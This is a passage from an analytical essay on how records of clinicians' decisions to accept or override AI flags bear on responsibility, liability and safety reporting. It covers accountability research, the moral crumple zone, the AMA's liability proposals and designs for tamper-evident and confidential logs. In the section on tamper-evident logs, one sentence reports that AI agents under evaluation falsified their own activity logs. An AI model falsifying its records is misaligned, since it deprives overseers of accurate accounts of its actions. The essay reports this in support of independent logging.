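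The Upwork workers accepted fewer recommendations but did not get better at choosing which ones to accept. They were no more accurate in the cases where they switched or in those where they didn't. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* similarly found that the way advice was presented affected how often participants followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they corrected the AI's errors. If observation mainly changes how often people agree with the AI, its value depends on whether they agreed too much or too little beforehand. Almog cites a study of a bail court in which 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A record that discouraged those judges from overriding might have improved their decisions, even if it also prevented some good overrides.

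### What accountability does to judgement

In a 1999 review of psychological research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability, or having to answer for one's decisions, can make people think more carefully, but only under certain conditions. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy, and whose view they don't know. If they know that person's view, they tend to adopt it. Another review, Hall (2015), cites research that links accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations.

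Office politics can have the same result. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which professional staff from several agencies discussed advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions hold when a patient's file contains an AI flag. The radiologist knows beforehand that someone may question her decision, but the flag also shows her what a critic would say she should have done. The critic will probably know what happened to the patient, and if the case reaches a jury, the jurors will know little about radiology.

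Lerner and Tetlock also found that the effect of accountability depends on whether people answer for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). People who answer only for outcomes may choose whatever would be easiest to defend if the outcome is bad. Answering for the process gives people more reason to be careful, because they can defend a careful decision even if it goes wrong.

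This advantage has limits. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which process accountability consistently improved judgement in simple tasks but not in more complex ones. Each piece of information in the simple tasks counts for or against an answer on its own, whereas in the complex tasks the meaning of one piece depends on another, just as a bright spot on a head scan means something different if it also appears on an earlier scan. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review evidence for the benefits of process accountability in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, but warn of blind spots in that research.

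Accountability can also reduce automation bias, in which case a log would encourage disagreement. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

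The results with professionals were weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Another record might likewise have little effect on radiologists, who already answer to patients and licensing boards.

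The students in these experiments were accountable for their accuracy, whether they followed the aid or ignored it. A log that records reasons only for overrides makes people accountable for disagreeing, so the student experiments are not evidence that such a log improves judgement.

### Written reasons for antibiotics

The best field evidence on required reasons comes from a trial that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in 2016. It studied antibiotic prescribing for colds, flu and acute bronchitis, which antibiotics rarely help, in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. In some practices, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses was asked to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's chart. If the clinician typed nothing, a note that no justification had been given appeared instead. Cancelling the order dismissed the request.

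Over 18 months, the prescribing rate fell from 23.2 to 5.2 percent in these practices and from 24.1 to 13.1 percent in the control practices. The researchers attributed a fall of 7 percentage points to the justifications. In a follow-up study, they found that prescribing rose again in the year after the prompts ended, which suggests that many clinicians had been responding to the prompt and had not permanently changed their minds about antibiotics.

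The pilot for this research, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that requiring justifications had no significant effect on these prescriptions. But the rate fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent across all the clinicians in the pilot, who had taken an educational course beforehand, and this left few prescriptions for a justification to prevent. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials in children, found that accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than approaches such as communication training or stand-alone software.

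Meeker's trial shows that asking doctors to write a reason in the chart can change what they do. It is weaker evidence that giving reasons improves their thinking. An antibiotic for a cold is nearly always a mistake, so making one more tedious to prescribe will improve care, even if nobody reads the reasons doctors write.

Radiologists are usually right to dismiss a flag. At the invented hospital, they are right in 590 of their 600 dismissals a year. If a compulsory reason box deterred 60 of the 600 at random, the radiologists would, on average, follow up 59 false alarms and catch one bleed. That would be worthwhile only if missing a bleed were more than 59 times as bad as an unneeded follow-up. They would probably follow up the flags they were least sure about dismissing, which would include more of the bleeds, so there could be fewer false alarms for each bleed caught. The ratio would be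 worse if they instead followed up the flags whose dismissals took longest to explain.

Requiring a reason is more likely to improve a radiologist's judgement if she has to check something before she can answer honestly. To write "Calcification, unchanged since 2023", she has to open the earlier scan, and she may find that the spot has grown. Timing also matters. The antibiotic prompt appeared while clinicians could still cancel the order, but a radiologist asked for a reason after signing her report can only defend it. She can choose "Not clinically significant" from a menu without looking at the scan again. That extra step slightly discourages disagreement, and discourages it more if she expects a lawyer to read her answer.

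A hospital could find out which effect its reason box has by switching it on in randomly chosen weeks and checking the diagnoses later. If the box makes radiologists think, they should reject fewer of the AI's correct bleed alerts in those weeks, but about as many of its false alarms as in other weeks. If it only discourages disagreement, they should reject fewer of both.

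## What a record can show about responsibility

Trying out a reason box in randomly chosen weeks would show a hospital how its radiologists behave on average, but the man with the missed bleed wants to know what one radiologist did on one afternoon and whether she is responsible for what happened to him. That could mean she caused his injury, is to blame for it, owes him an explanation, or owes him compensation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in 1968. A record helps establish each of these to a different extent.

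| Sense of "responsible" | What someone would have to establish | What the head-scan record contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the injury | Reporting the bleed that afternoon would have prevented or reduced it | The times of the scan, the report and the later treatment |
| Is to blame | She did less than a competent radiologist would have done with the same information | What the screen displayed, which images she opened, how often flags are wrong |
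| Owes an explanation | The decision was hers | Her signature and her stated reason |
| Owes compensation | A law or contract requires her, or someone on her behalf, to pay | Part of the evidence, but not the insurance policy or the vendor's contract |

A person can be responsible for an injury in one sense but not in another. The radiologist's report may have caused the injury without her being to blame, if the bleed was too faint for any competent radiologist to recognise. If she dismissed the flag without looking, but the bleed was already untreatable, she is to blame for carelessness although she did not cause the injury. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence even if the employers did nothing wrong, and New Zealand compensates patients for many treatment injuries whether or not anyone was at fault. The radiologist owes the man an explanation in all of these cases.

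A decision record best shows who owes an explanation for a decision, because the signature identifies who made it. It is much weaker evidence that this person is to blame, though people easily infer one from the other.

### From a log entry to blame

The man's lawyer might argue that the radiologist is to blame because the log shows that she saw the flag, and she had the time and authority to act on it but overrode it without a good reason. A record can correctly support each of these premises, but it can also make a false one look true.

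A click on the outline and a typed comment about that part of the brain would be good evidence that she saw the flag. An entry that software assembled without her is much less reliable. Suppose the AI server's clock is eight minutes slow. The flag reaches her screen at 14:10, a minute after she signs the report, but the server logs it at 14:02. Another program later compares the flag with her report and, because they differ, stores the code "rejected". Anyone reading the log would think that she had the warning for seven minutes and overrode it, when she had not seen it. An investigator could discover the error by comparing the server's clock with the reporting system's, but only if they thought to check. Staff also sometimes work under a colleague's login, so the entry might name the wrong person.

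If the clocks were right, seven minutes looks like plenty of time to open an earlier scan, but whether the radiologist could spare it depends on the rest of her shift. Suppose she has 420 minutes to report 84 scans of all kinds, or five minutes each. Twelve of them carry an AI flag, and checking a flag properly takes an extra five minutes. Checking all twelve would take another hour, so she would have to stay late or cut the other 72 scans to about four minutes each. She has time to check the one flag that turns out to matter, but she has to divide up her shift before she knows which one that is. A reviewer could see how busy she was from the audit trail for the whole shift, but not from the entries for one patient.

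Authority is even harder to determine from a log, because the log normally records which button a person pressed but not which options were unavailable. Suppose benefits software recommends suspending a woman's payments because her employer's income report is missing. The caseworker sees payslips in the file and thinks the payments should continue, but suspension is the default and only a supervisor can change it. No supervisor is on duty, and the caseworker cannot close the case without pressing "confirm". The log will show the caseworker's name, the time and "suspension confirmed", just as it would if the caseworker had agreed. A radiologist who rejects a flag may also have had little choice, if she wanted a repeat scan but the hospital had no scanner free that night.

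Choosing "Not clinically significant" from a menu shows almost nothing about whether she had a good reason. The audit trail is sometimes better evidence than the stated reason. If it shows that she opened the 2023 scan at 14:05, she probably compared the two scans, whatever she chose from the menu. If she typed "unchanged since 2023" but nobody opened the old scan that day, the reason looks invented, though she might have relied on the old written report or remembered the patient.

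Reviewers also have to judge the reason by what she could have known at 14:09. This is difficult once they have seen the bleed, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion may be too strong. She may deserve some of the blame while the hospital that gave her 84 scans deserves more.

### One lawsuit and 200 dismissals

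Suppose a radiologist dismisses 200 of the software's bleed warnings in a year, and 196 are false alarms but 4 are correct. One of the four patients with a bleed sues. The log entry for his scan contains the correct warning, the radiologist's rejection of it and a report of "no acute bleed". Someone who reads only that entry may conclude that the software found the bleed and the radiologist ignored it for no obvious reason.

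The year's record shows that she was right in 98 percent of her dismissals. Whether that fully answers the lawsuit depends on how often the system's flags were right. If only 2 percent of them were real, she could have dismissed every flag without opening it and still been right 98 percent of the time.

The flags she accepted are therefore needed too. Suppose she accepted 60, all of them real bleeds. Then 64 of the 260 flags she saw were real. Someone who dismissed 200 of the 260 at random would have dismissed about 49 real bleeds. She dismissed 4, so she must have been telling good flags from bad ones.

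The single entry is still some evidence of how carefully the radiologist works. Suppose half of the hospital's radiologists are careful and dismiss, on average, 4 of every 64 real bleeds that the software flags. The other half are hasty and dismiss 12. If everyone sees the same number of flags, hasty radiologists make 12 of every 16 such mistakes. A court that knows only about one mistake should therefore put the chance that a hasty radiologist made it at 75 percent.

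The count for the year is much stronger evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion. If each flag is a separate chance to make a mistake, a careful radiologist is about 66 times as likely as a hasty one to end the year with exactly 4 mistakes. Once the court knows the total, it learns nothing more about which kind of radiologist she is from the fact that one of the four patients sued, because that patient's case is already included in the count.

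But being a careful radiologist in general doesn't prove that she was careful at 14:02. She may have studied 199 flags before dismissing them, then dismissed this one without studying it because her phone rang. US evidence rules reflect this by generally barring a party from using someone's good record to prove that they took care on a particular occasion, although they allow evidence of a specific habit, such as always opening the previous scan. Jurors might therefore hear how often the system's flags are wrong but not about her other 199 dismissals.

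Her colleagues could learn more from the four mistakes than the court does, because a lawsuit over one scan would not reveal a pattern across them. If three of them came in the last hour of a night shift, the hospital has found a problem with its rota. If all four bleeds were in the same part of the brain, she may need training.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can end up taking the blame for what it did, despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system. A summary of an earlier version, *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, contrasts this with the usual promise of a "human in the loop" whose judgement can always overrule the machine, though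 in practice control is spread over many people.

Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and the way the media covered them. One was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light in the control room led the operators to think the valve was shut. The light showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. The operators then made things worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. A list of their actions would look damning, but it would leave out the engineers' earlier decision about what to wire the light to.

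Writing about doctors in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Johns Hopkins researchers argued that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling how AI is used, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). They noted that people consistently regard physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology.

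The finding that people blame doctors most is about perceptions, and it is consistent with the mock-juror experiments. Saying that doctors are blamed "unduly" requires further argument, because people could be right to blame them most. They are wrong to the extent that doctors have less control than they appear to have.

Logs can make that control look greater than it is. Software automatically records a click with a name and a time to the second, but it doesn't record the decisions to make an alert orange, to set the threshold where it is, to put "Not clinically significant" at the top of the menu, or to give one radiologist 84 scans. People made those decisions once, perhaps years earlier, and any surviving evidence is in contracts, committee minutes and emails that aren't filed under the patient's name.

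Suppose the vendor had offered the hospital a version of the head-scan software that finds the same bleeds but raises 5 false alarms in every 1,000 scans instead of 59, and the hospital had put off the upgrade to save money. With the new version, the radiologist would have seen about 17 false alarms in the year instead of 196, and she might have taken the man's flag more seriously. Her log contains 200 dismissals under her name, but the hospital's decision to delay the upgrade, which led to most of them, would be recorded in one line of the minutes of a budget meeting.

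A lawyer can request the meeting minutes that record a decision, as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case requested documents on that tool's design. But the lawyer must first suspect that the decision exists, and a dispute over the minutes can last months, while the hospital can quickly export the record of a clinician's click. An investigator with limited time will tend to explain the injury with whatever is already in the file.

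### The last clear chance

A good reply to all this is that, whatever the engineers and managers did, the radiologist was the last person who could have prevented the injury, and the only one of them who had the man's scan in front of her. She holds a licence because patients cannot check her work. If she could excuse a mistake by blaming the software, her signature would give them very little assurance. She also has more authority than a patient to complain about a bad tool or refuse to use it.

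The reply is strongest when the software was right. The radiologist had full control over her report and overruled a correct warning, whereas Elish's operators had limited control over a system that misled them. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, slides from an insurance programme for nurses, lists "clinician nonadherence to correct output" as a type of error alongside wrong output from the model. The moral crumple zone applies to the radiologist's case only to the extent that the false alarms, the workload or the display made the correct warning hard to recognise.

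The legal rule called "last clear chance" supports the reply less than its name suggests. In the English case that started it, *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey in the road with its legs tied, and a wagon ran it over. He could recover its value despite his own carelessness, because the driver could still have avoided the animal. The rule settled whether a careless victim could sue, not how to divide blame among several people who had harmed someone else. Most US states have since replaced it with comparative fault, under which a court assigns each party a percentage of the fault.

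Having the last chance to catch the error is a reason to hold the radiologist responsible, but not a reason to hold only her responsible. How much responsibility it gives her depends on how clear the chance was. NSO's slides suggest three things to consider about the opportunity to catch an error: how closely the output is coupled to what happens next, how urgent the decision is, and whether anyone has an opening to intervene. A radiologist who had plenty of time and could open the old scan with one click had a very clear chance, while the caseworker with only one working button had none, even though the log names both of them.

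### Approvals that nobody considered

A record can also make an organisation look better than it should. If a log shows that a named employee approved every decision, the organisation can offer it as proof that employees were in charge, even if they clicked to approve without reviewing the decisions.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims where the test did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process was a simple check of billing codes, applied after patients had received care. A record with only a doctor's name and a date would not have shown whether a review took 1.2 seconds or 20 minutes. The timing data exposed the practice, but an organisation that wanted to look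 careful would have good reason not to keep such data.

The time a reviewer takes to approve a case doesn't prove whether she read it. She may have spent ten minutes reading it in another program before approving it with one quick click, and a window may have stayed open for half an hour because someone went to lunch. Timing is most informative across many cases. If a reviewer approves 400 benefit suspensions in 20 minutes, one every three seconds, she may have read a few of them beforehand, but she can't have read them all.

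Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can legitimise faulty systems, because officials adopt them in reliance on a check that people are unable to perform. The reviewer is then worse off than if the agency had openly automated the decision, because the approvals that show regulators a human decides also identify her as the person who decided when a suspension turns out to be wrong.

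### The American Medical Association's proposal

Doctors' organisations have begun to ask legislators to divide responsibility differently. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. It also objects to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such a clause can make a hospital or practice pay for claims against the vendor, even when the vendor is at fault. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the AMA's reasoning that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

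In November the AMA asked for federal and state laws on this. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that it wants physicians protected when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires a particular product and it makes a harmful error, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The Greater Louisville Medical Society, a county society in Kentucky, had already proposed a resolution on the subject, *Protecting Physicians from Proprietary Clinical Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), for its state association's August meeting.

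The AMA's best examples are errors that the doctor has no means of catching. An AI system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to check what information it used. In triage, software might underestimate how ill someone is without the attending doctor knowing.

One objection to protecting doctors from liability is that patients could be left with nobody to sue. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If a state protected the doctors as well and changed nothing else, a family in that position might get nothing. The AMA's demands on vendors are meant to prevent this, so the objection applies mainly to a law that protects physicians without including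 those demands. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are already concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. If he is right, patients are gaining someone to sue even without new legislation, and doctors have less need of a special law.

Another objection is that the AMA wants doctors to keep the authority but lose the liability that comes with it. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool and physician oversight as essential. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, one of them would have doctors direct how the tools are used and would subject the tools to rules on liability and documentation. The two positions are consistent if doctors answer for their own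 judgement and vendors answer for faults that no doctor could have detected. Someone would still have to sort real cases into those two groups, and many would fall in between.

The proposal could also strengthen the pressure to agree with AI. The radiologist who dismissed a correct flag would gain little from the proposal, because the product worked and the mistake was hers. A radiologist who accepted a false flag and put a patient through needless treatment would have a better claim to protection. An unsure doctor has one more reason to follow the AI's advice if the law protects doctors who follow wrong advice but not those who reject correct advice. The AMA could answer that using a tool "as intended" includes thinking about its output, so a doctor who accepted it blindly would not be protected. A court would then have to decide whether the doctor had thought about the output, usually from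 a record that gives no reason for agreeing.

Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how the systems perform, because buyers have trouble identifying flaws in a "black box." AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is asking the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. If nobody monitors a system, there may be no local error rate to show whether a doctor's trust or distrust was reasonable.

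Shifting liability to vendors would also make it more important to keep evidence of what their software did, including the recordings and first drafts that ambient scribes produce. In the Raphael case, the AMA argued that patients should have no right to that material.

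## Ways to design the record

If liability depends on whether the software or the doctor was at fault, courts and hospitals need records that let them distinguish the two. A hospital could change what it records, who may see the records, or how long it keeps them.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement saved before the output appears | Nobody can tell whether the AI influenced the decision | Extra time on every case | Used in experiments, not tested in routine hospital work |
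| Reasons for a sample of agreements | Staff have to defend only their disagreements | More reasons to write | Only proposed |
| Output stored as displayed, with version and error rate | Later readers misjudge what the person saw | Software changes and follow-up of patients | Standards can store parts of it |
| Override rates without names | Staff change decisions to look good | Careless individuals are harder to find | Tests covered only named rates |
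| Tamper-evident log | Someone edits the record after an injury | Extra computing and possible delays | One working system, but only a proposal for clinical AI |
| Protected report for learning | Staff hide their real reasons | Injured people may lose evidence | Long used in aviation, apparently untried for AI overrides |

### Changing what goes into the record

To record the radiologist's first judgement, the software hides the flag until she has clicked "bleed", "no bleed" or "unsure". It stores her answer, displays the flag, and then stores her final answer separately. It has to prompt her on every scan or a random selection, because a prompt that appeared only on flagged scans would reveal the flag. At 20 seconds a scan, answering for all 84 scans in her shift would take 28 minutes. The ear study used this design. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan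 before seeing the flag. But the design is hard to defend in emergencies, when the software is useful because it gives its result early.

Asking people to explain some agreements as well as their overrides would narrow the difference in effort between agreeing and disagreeing. In every 1,000 scans in the lung-clot study, radiologists rejected about 17 of the AI's positive findings and accepted about 90. If the software asked about all 17 rejections and a random fifth of the acceptances, radiologists would write 35 reasons instead of the 107 needed to explain every decision. Agreeing would still be easier, since four in five acceptances would need no reason. If the software instead asked about a random third of all positive findings, radiologists would write about 36 reasons and agreeing would save them no effort, but the hospital would have no recorded reason for two-thirds of the overrides.

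Until 2023, a rule at the Reagan National Airport control tower in Washington required supervisors to log the time and reason whenever they combined the helicopter controller's job with another controller's, and whenever they separated the two. On January 29, 2025, after the tower had dropped the rule, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near the airport while one controller was doing both jobs, killing all 67 people on board. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports the board's conclusion that dropping the rule had made supervisors less likely to consider the risks of combining the jobs. This supports asking for reasons, but it is the investigators' judgement about one tower, not a measured effect.

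To store the output exactly as displayed, the hospital saves the image or text each time someone opens it, with the model version and the error rate known that day. The error rate takes the most work, because staff have to find out what happened to patients. It also stays uncertain for a long time after each update. The invented hospital gets about 65 flags a month. If 16 of the first 65 flags from a new version are right, the true share of correct flags could be from about 15 to 35 percent. Recording "25 percent" without that range could mislead a jury, and the radiologist may never have seen the figure.

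A hospital could also report override rates by tool, site or shift, without naming anyone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that AI developers publish how many decisions staff challenged, how many changed as a result, and how many were stopped. It warns against treating the number of stops as a score. In Almog's experiments, people used AI less when others could see how often they followed it. This is a reason to leave out names, but the experiments did not test rates reported without names.

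A department's average rejection rate can hide a radiologist who rejects correct AI flags. Suppose ten radiologists each see 100 flags for bleeds, of which 25 are real. Nine of them reject only the 75 false alarms, and the tenth rejects everything. The department's rejection rate is 77.5 percent instead of 75, a difference that could easily go unnoticed, although the tenth radiologist has missed 25 bleeds. Someone in the hospital therefore needs to be able to see individual results, even if the published report omits them.

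### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the text behind it. If someone changes "rejected" to "not opened" in yesterday's entry, the recalculated hashes for that entry and every later one will no longer match the stored ones.

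Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and then recalculate every hash. To guard against this, the hospital could send the latest hash to an outside organisation each evening. The hash contains no readable patient data and, in a common version, is only 64 characters long.

Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, built such a log into a system that reviews insurance appeals, which decided 10 of 11 test cases correctly. The test did not measure whether anyone could tamper with the log, and Seck does not claim that the design would satisfy a regulator. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a similar log for doctors' AI tools but have not built a prototype. They warn that public blockchains, one way to secure a log, could be too slow for clinical care. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026),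 in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose logging people's approvals and overrides of AI agents. They illustrate this with an email agent but do not evaluate it.

The main weakness of these logs is that they protect false entries as well as true ones. If the AI server's clock is eight minutes slow, the chain will preserve the wrong time, and a court may trust the entry more because nobody has altered it. Who writes the log also matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a separate system to record what an AI agent does, noting that agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs in July 2026.

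### Separating learning from discipline

None of these designs gives the radiologist a safe place to write "Fourth false alarm today". The hospital could keep two records. The first would describe what happened and give her clinical reason for her decision, and the patient could obtain it. In the second, she could tell safety staff about the false alarms, her workload or her own mistake, and neither her employer nor a licensing board could use what she wrote there to punish her.

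Pilots, controllers and others in aviation can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing reports. NASA (2017) describes the system as a "Reporting System for Learning" rather than an accountability or enforcement system. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA's deputy administrator at the time insisted on strong immunity so that people would talk.

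A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, but the protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Airlines and other operators also run their own reporting programmes with the FAA and, usually, a union. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* lists 767 of these programmes at 262 operators. The lawyer Tyler Conklin points out that they don't give blanket immunity either.

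Pilots can't choose what a cockpit voice recorder captures, so the law instead restricts how others use the recordings. Under the rule in eCFR, the FAA does not use them to fine pilots or take action against their licences. The NTSB may publish transcripts but not audio. NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces that ban to a 1988 crash, where the recorder had captured the crew joking about flight attendants' dating habits just before take-off.

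Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, people who sue after a crash can still get a recording, but only if a judge first listens to it in private and decides that the available transcripts are not enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary. The judge must then limit its use to that case and seal it if it becomes evidence. The NTSB's report on the cause of a crash is not admissible in a suit for damages, but the board's rules allow its investigators' factual reports.

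### What has limited aviation's success

Before the Washington collision, pilots had used the confidential programmes to warn about helicopters. Homendy counts 85 reports of close calls near the airport in one group of programmes between February 2020 and October 2024, or about 18 a year. Position data show that helicopters and airplanes came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of those encounters may have been safe, but the voluntary reports did not show how often aircraft came close.

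The FAA's larger failure was not acting on the information it had. After a near-collision in 2013, tower controllers unsuccessfully proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route. An NTSB official who presented the investigation's findings to the board, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, said that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made a facility look bad. A hospital that collected confidential complaints about false alarms but never changed the threshold would have the same problem.

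Restrictions on use also leave gaps. Most cockpit recorders used to keep only two hours of sound. In 2017 an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a taxiway in San Francisco where other aircraft were waiting, and the recorder overwrote the evidence before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extends the minimum to 25 hours for new aircraft, which adds no more than about $5,209 to the cost of each recorder. Pilots and their unions objected that employers could misuse the recordings and that crews might censor themselves. The FAA replied that it could not use recordings to impose penalties, but acknowledged that it does not control what airlines do with recordings they own. Radiologists might also reasonably worry more about their employer than about a distant regulator.

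Technology can also undermine a legal restriction. In May 2026, NPR reported that people had reconstructed cockpit audio from images of sound frequencies that the NTSB had published after a cargo plane crash. One of them, who said he knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes with AI tools. The NTSB temporarily closed public access to all its investigation files.

### Why an injured person may object

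Suppose the radiologist enters "Calcification, unchanged since 2023" in the chart but admits in a confidential report that she never opened the 2023 scan. The hospital would then be keeping the true reason from the man with the missed bleed, who would get only the false one. When the British government proposed a similar "safe space" for health investigations, Peter Walsh, then head of a charity for injured patients, said there was "no justification for hiding relevant information" about treatment from patients or families (AvMA's *Partial victory for openness as 'safe space' dropped for now*). APIL, which represents injury lawyers, argued that the plan would encourage secrecy.

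Fieldfisher's *Landmark court order requires HSSIB to disclose confidential interviews* describes a birth-injury claim in which the firm represented the claimant. Staff had given interviews to England's health safety investigators. The firm argued that the transcripts were probably the earliest accounts available and that the trial might depend on whose memory was right. The investigators replied that disclosure would deter staff from talking in future, but the court ordered it. Material held by a newer investigating body has stronger protection. Anyone who wants it must persuade the High Court, which weighs the interests of justice against the risk of deterring witnesses. The *HSSIB safe space fact sheet* sets out this test for an earlier draft law.

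The High Court took that risk seriously when it refused a coroner's request for protected material from an air-accident investigation, citing the substantial harm that routine disclosure would cause (2 Hare Court, 2022).

Patients also have more to lose from secrecy than many airline passengers do. On international flights, a treaty requires airlines to compensate injured passengers up to a limit without proof of negligence, whereas a US patient usually has to prove that the doctor was negligent. One option is to keep what the radiologist tells safety staff confidential, but not what the software recorded. The man could then still learn from the audit trail that nobody had opened the 2023 scan, and his lawyer could question the radiologist about it under oath.

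This arrangement works less well for credit decisions, because US law entitles a refused applicant to the principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't put one reason in the refusal letter and keep the real one in a confidential report.

### Keeping challengers' names private

Rosenbacke and colleagues designed a partly public, partly confidential record for AI developers' decisions, such as whether to release a model. Staff complete the record before anyone acts on the decision. An independent supervisor reads all of it, while the public gets a summary of who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it, and what happened. The supervisor keeps the challengers' names confidential so that junior staff can object without being punished, but anyone who overrode a warning is named.

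If the decision turns out badly, reviewers judge how people made it, including whether they answered the warning in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues say this could fail if the record has no consequences, in which case "the name is decoration", or if staff log objections only after the decision, when it is too late to change it.

One proposal is for hospitals and banks to record who acted on an AI output and who could have overruled it, but the rule on names would not transfer easily. At an AI developer, the person who objects and the person who decides are usually different people. A radiologist who rejects an AI's flag both objects and decides, and the patient is entitled to know who signed the report. The rule would suit a junior doctor who objects when a senior colleague accepts a false alarm. Nobody appears to have tested it in either setting.

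### Three positions on what to keep

Those who would keep everything argue that nobody knows in advance which items will matter, and that deletion favours whoever controls the data. Those who would keep only what entered the signed record argue that the signer is responsible only for that record. They can also argue that a dismissed flag is often just a software mistake, which doesn't belong in a patient's file, and that deleted data can't leak. A hospital that deletes the flags could still keep anonymous counts of them.

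The compromise is to keep the full record but restrict its use. The patient could obtain the AI output shown to the radiologist, the radiologist's response and her stated reason. Safety staff could read her other comments and her record on other scans, but managers could not use them to discipline her. A judge could release this material after reviewing it privately, as with cockpit recordings. In the United States this would probably need legislation, because existing legal privileges rarely cover logs from ordinary care.

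Suppose the radiologist saw the flag at 14:02 and opened the 2023 scan at 14:05. She rejected the flag as "Calcification, unchanged since 2023" and signed "no acute bleed" at 14:09. That evening she told safety staff that the flag had been her fourth false alarm of the day, but the spot was a bleed. The hospital keeps its ordinary audit trail under all three policies.

| | Keep everything | Keep only the signed record | Keep everything, restrict use |
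|---|---|---|---|
| What the patient could prove | The system flagged the bleed and she rejected it; he might also obtain her complaint | She opened an AI result, but not what it showed | The system flagged the bleed and she rejected it; he needs a judge's order for her complaint |
| What the hospital could prove | About three in four flags are false | When she opened each image | About three in four flags are false, if the law lets it use the totals |
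| What the radiologist could prove | She opened the old scan and gave a reason before signing | She opened the old scan, but not why she rejected the flag | She opened the old scan and gave a reason before signing |

Keeping only the signed record weakens the man's case most, although he could have an expert rerun the software on his scan. It also deprives the radiologist of her best evidence that she gave a reason before she knew the outcome. Keeping everything preserves both sides' evidence, but she may decide not to report the false alarms next time.

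Restricting use seems the best of the three for medicine, if the restriction binds the hospital as well as the patient. If the hospital wants jurors to hear that its radiologists were right in 590 of 600 dismissals, the man's expert must be able to check all 600. Otherwise the hospital could call the totals confidential except in years when they looked good.
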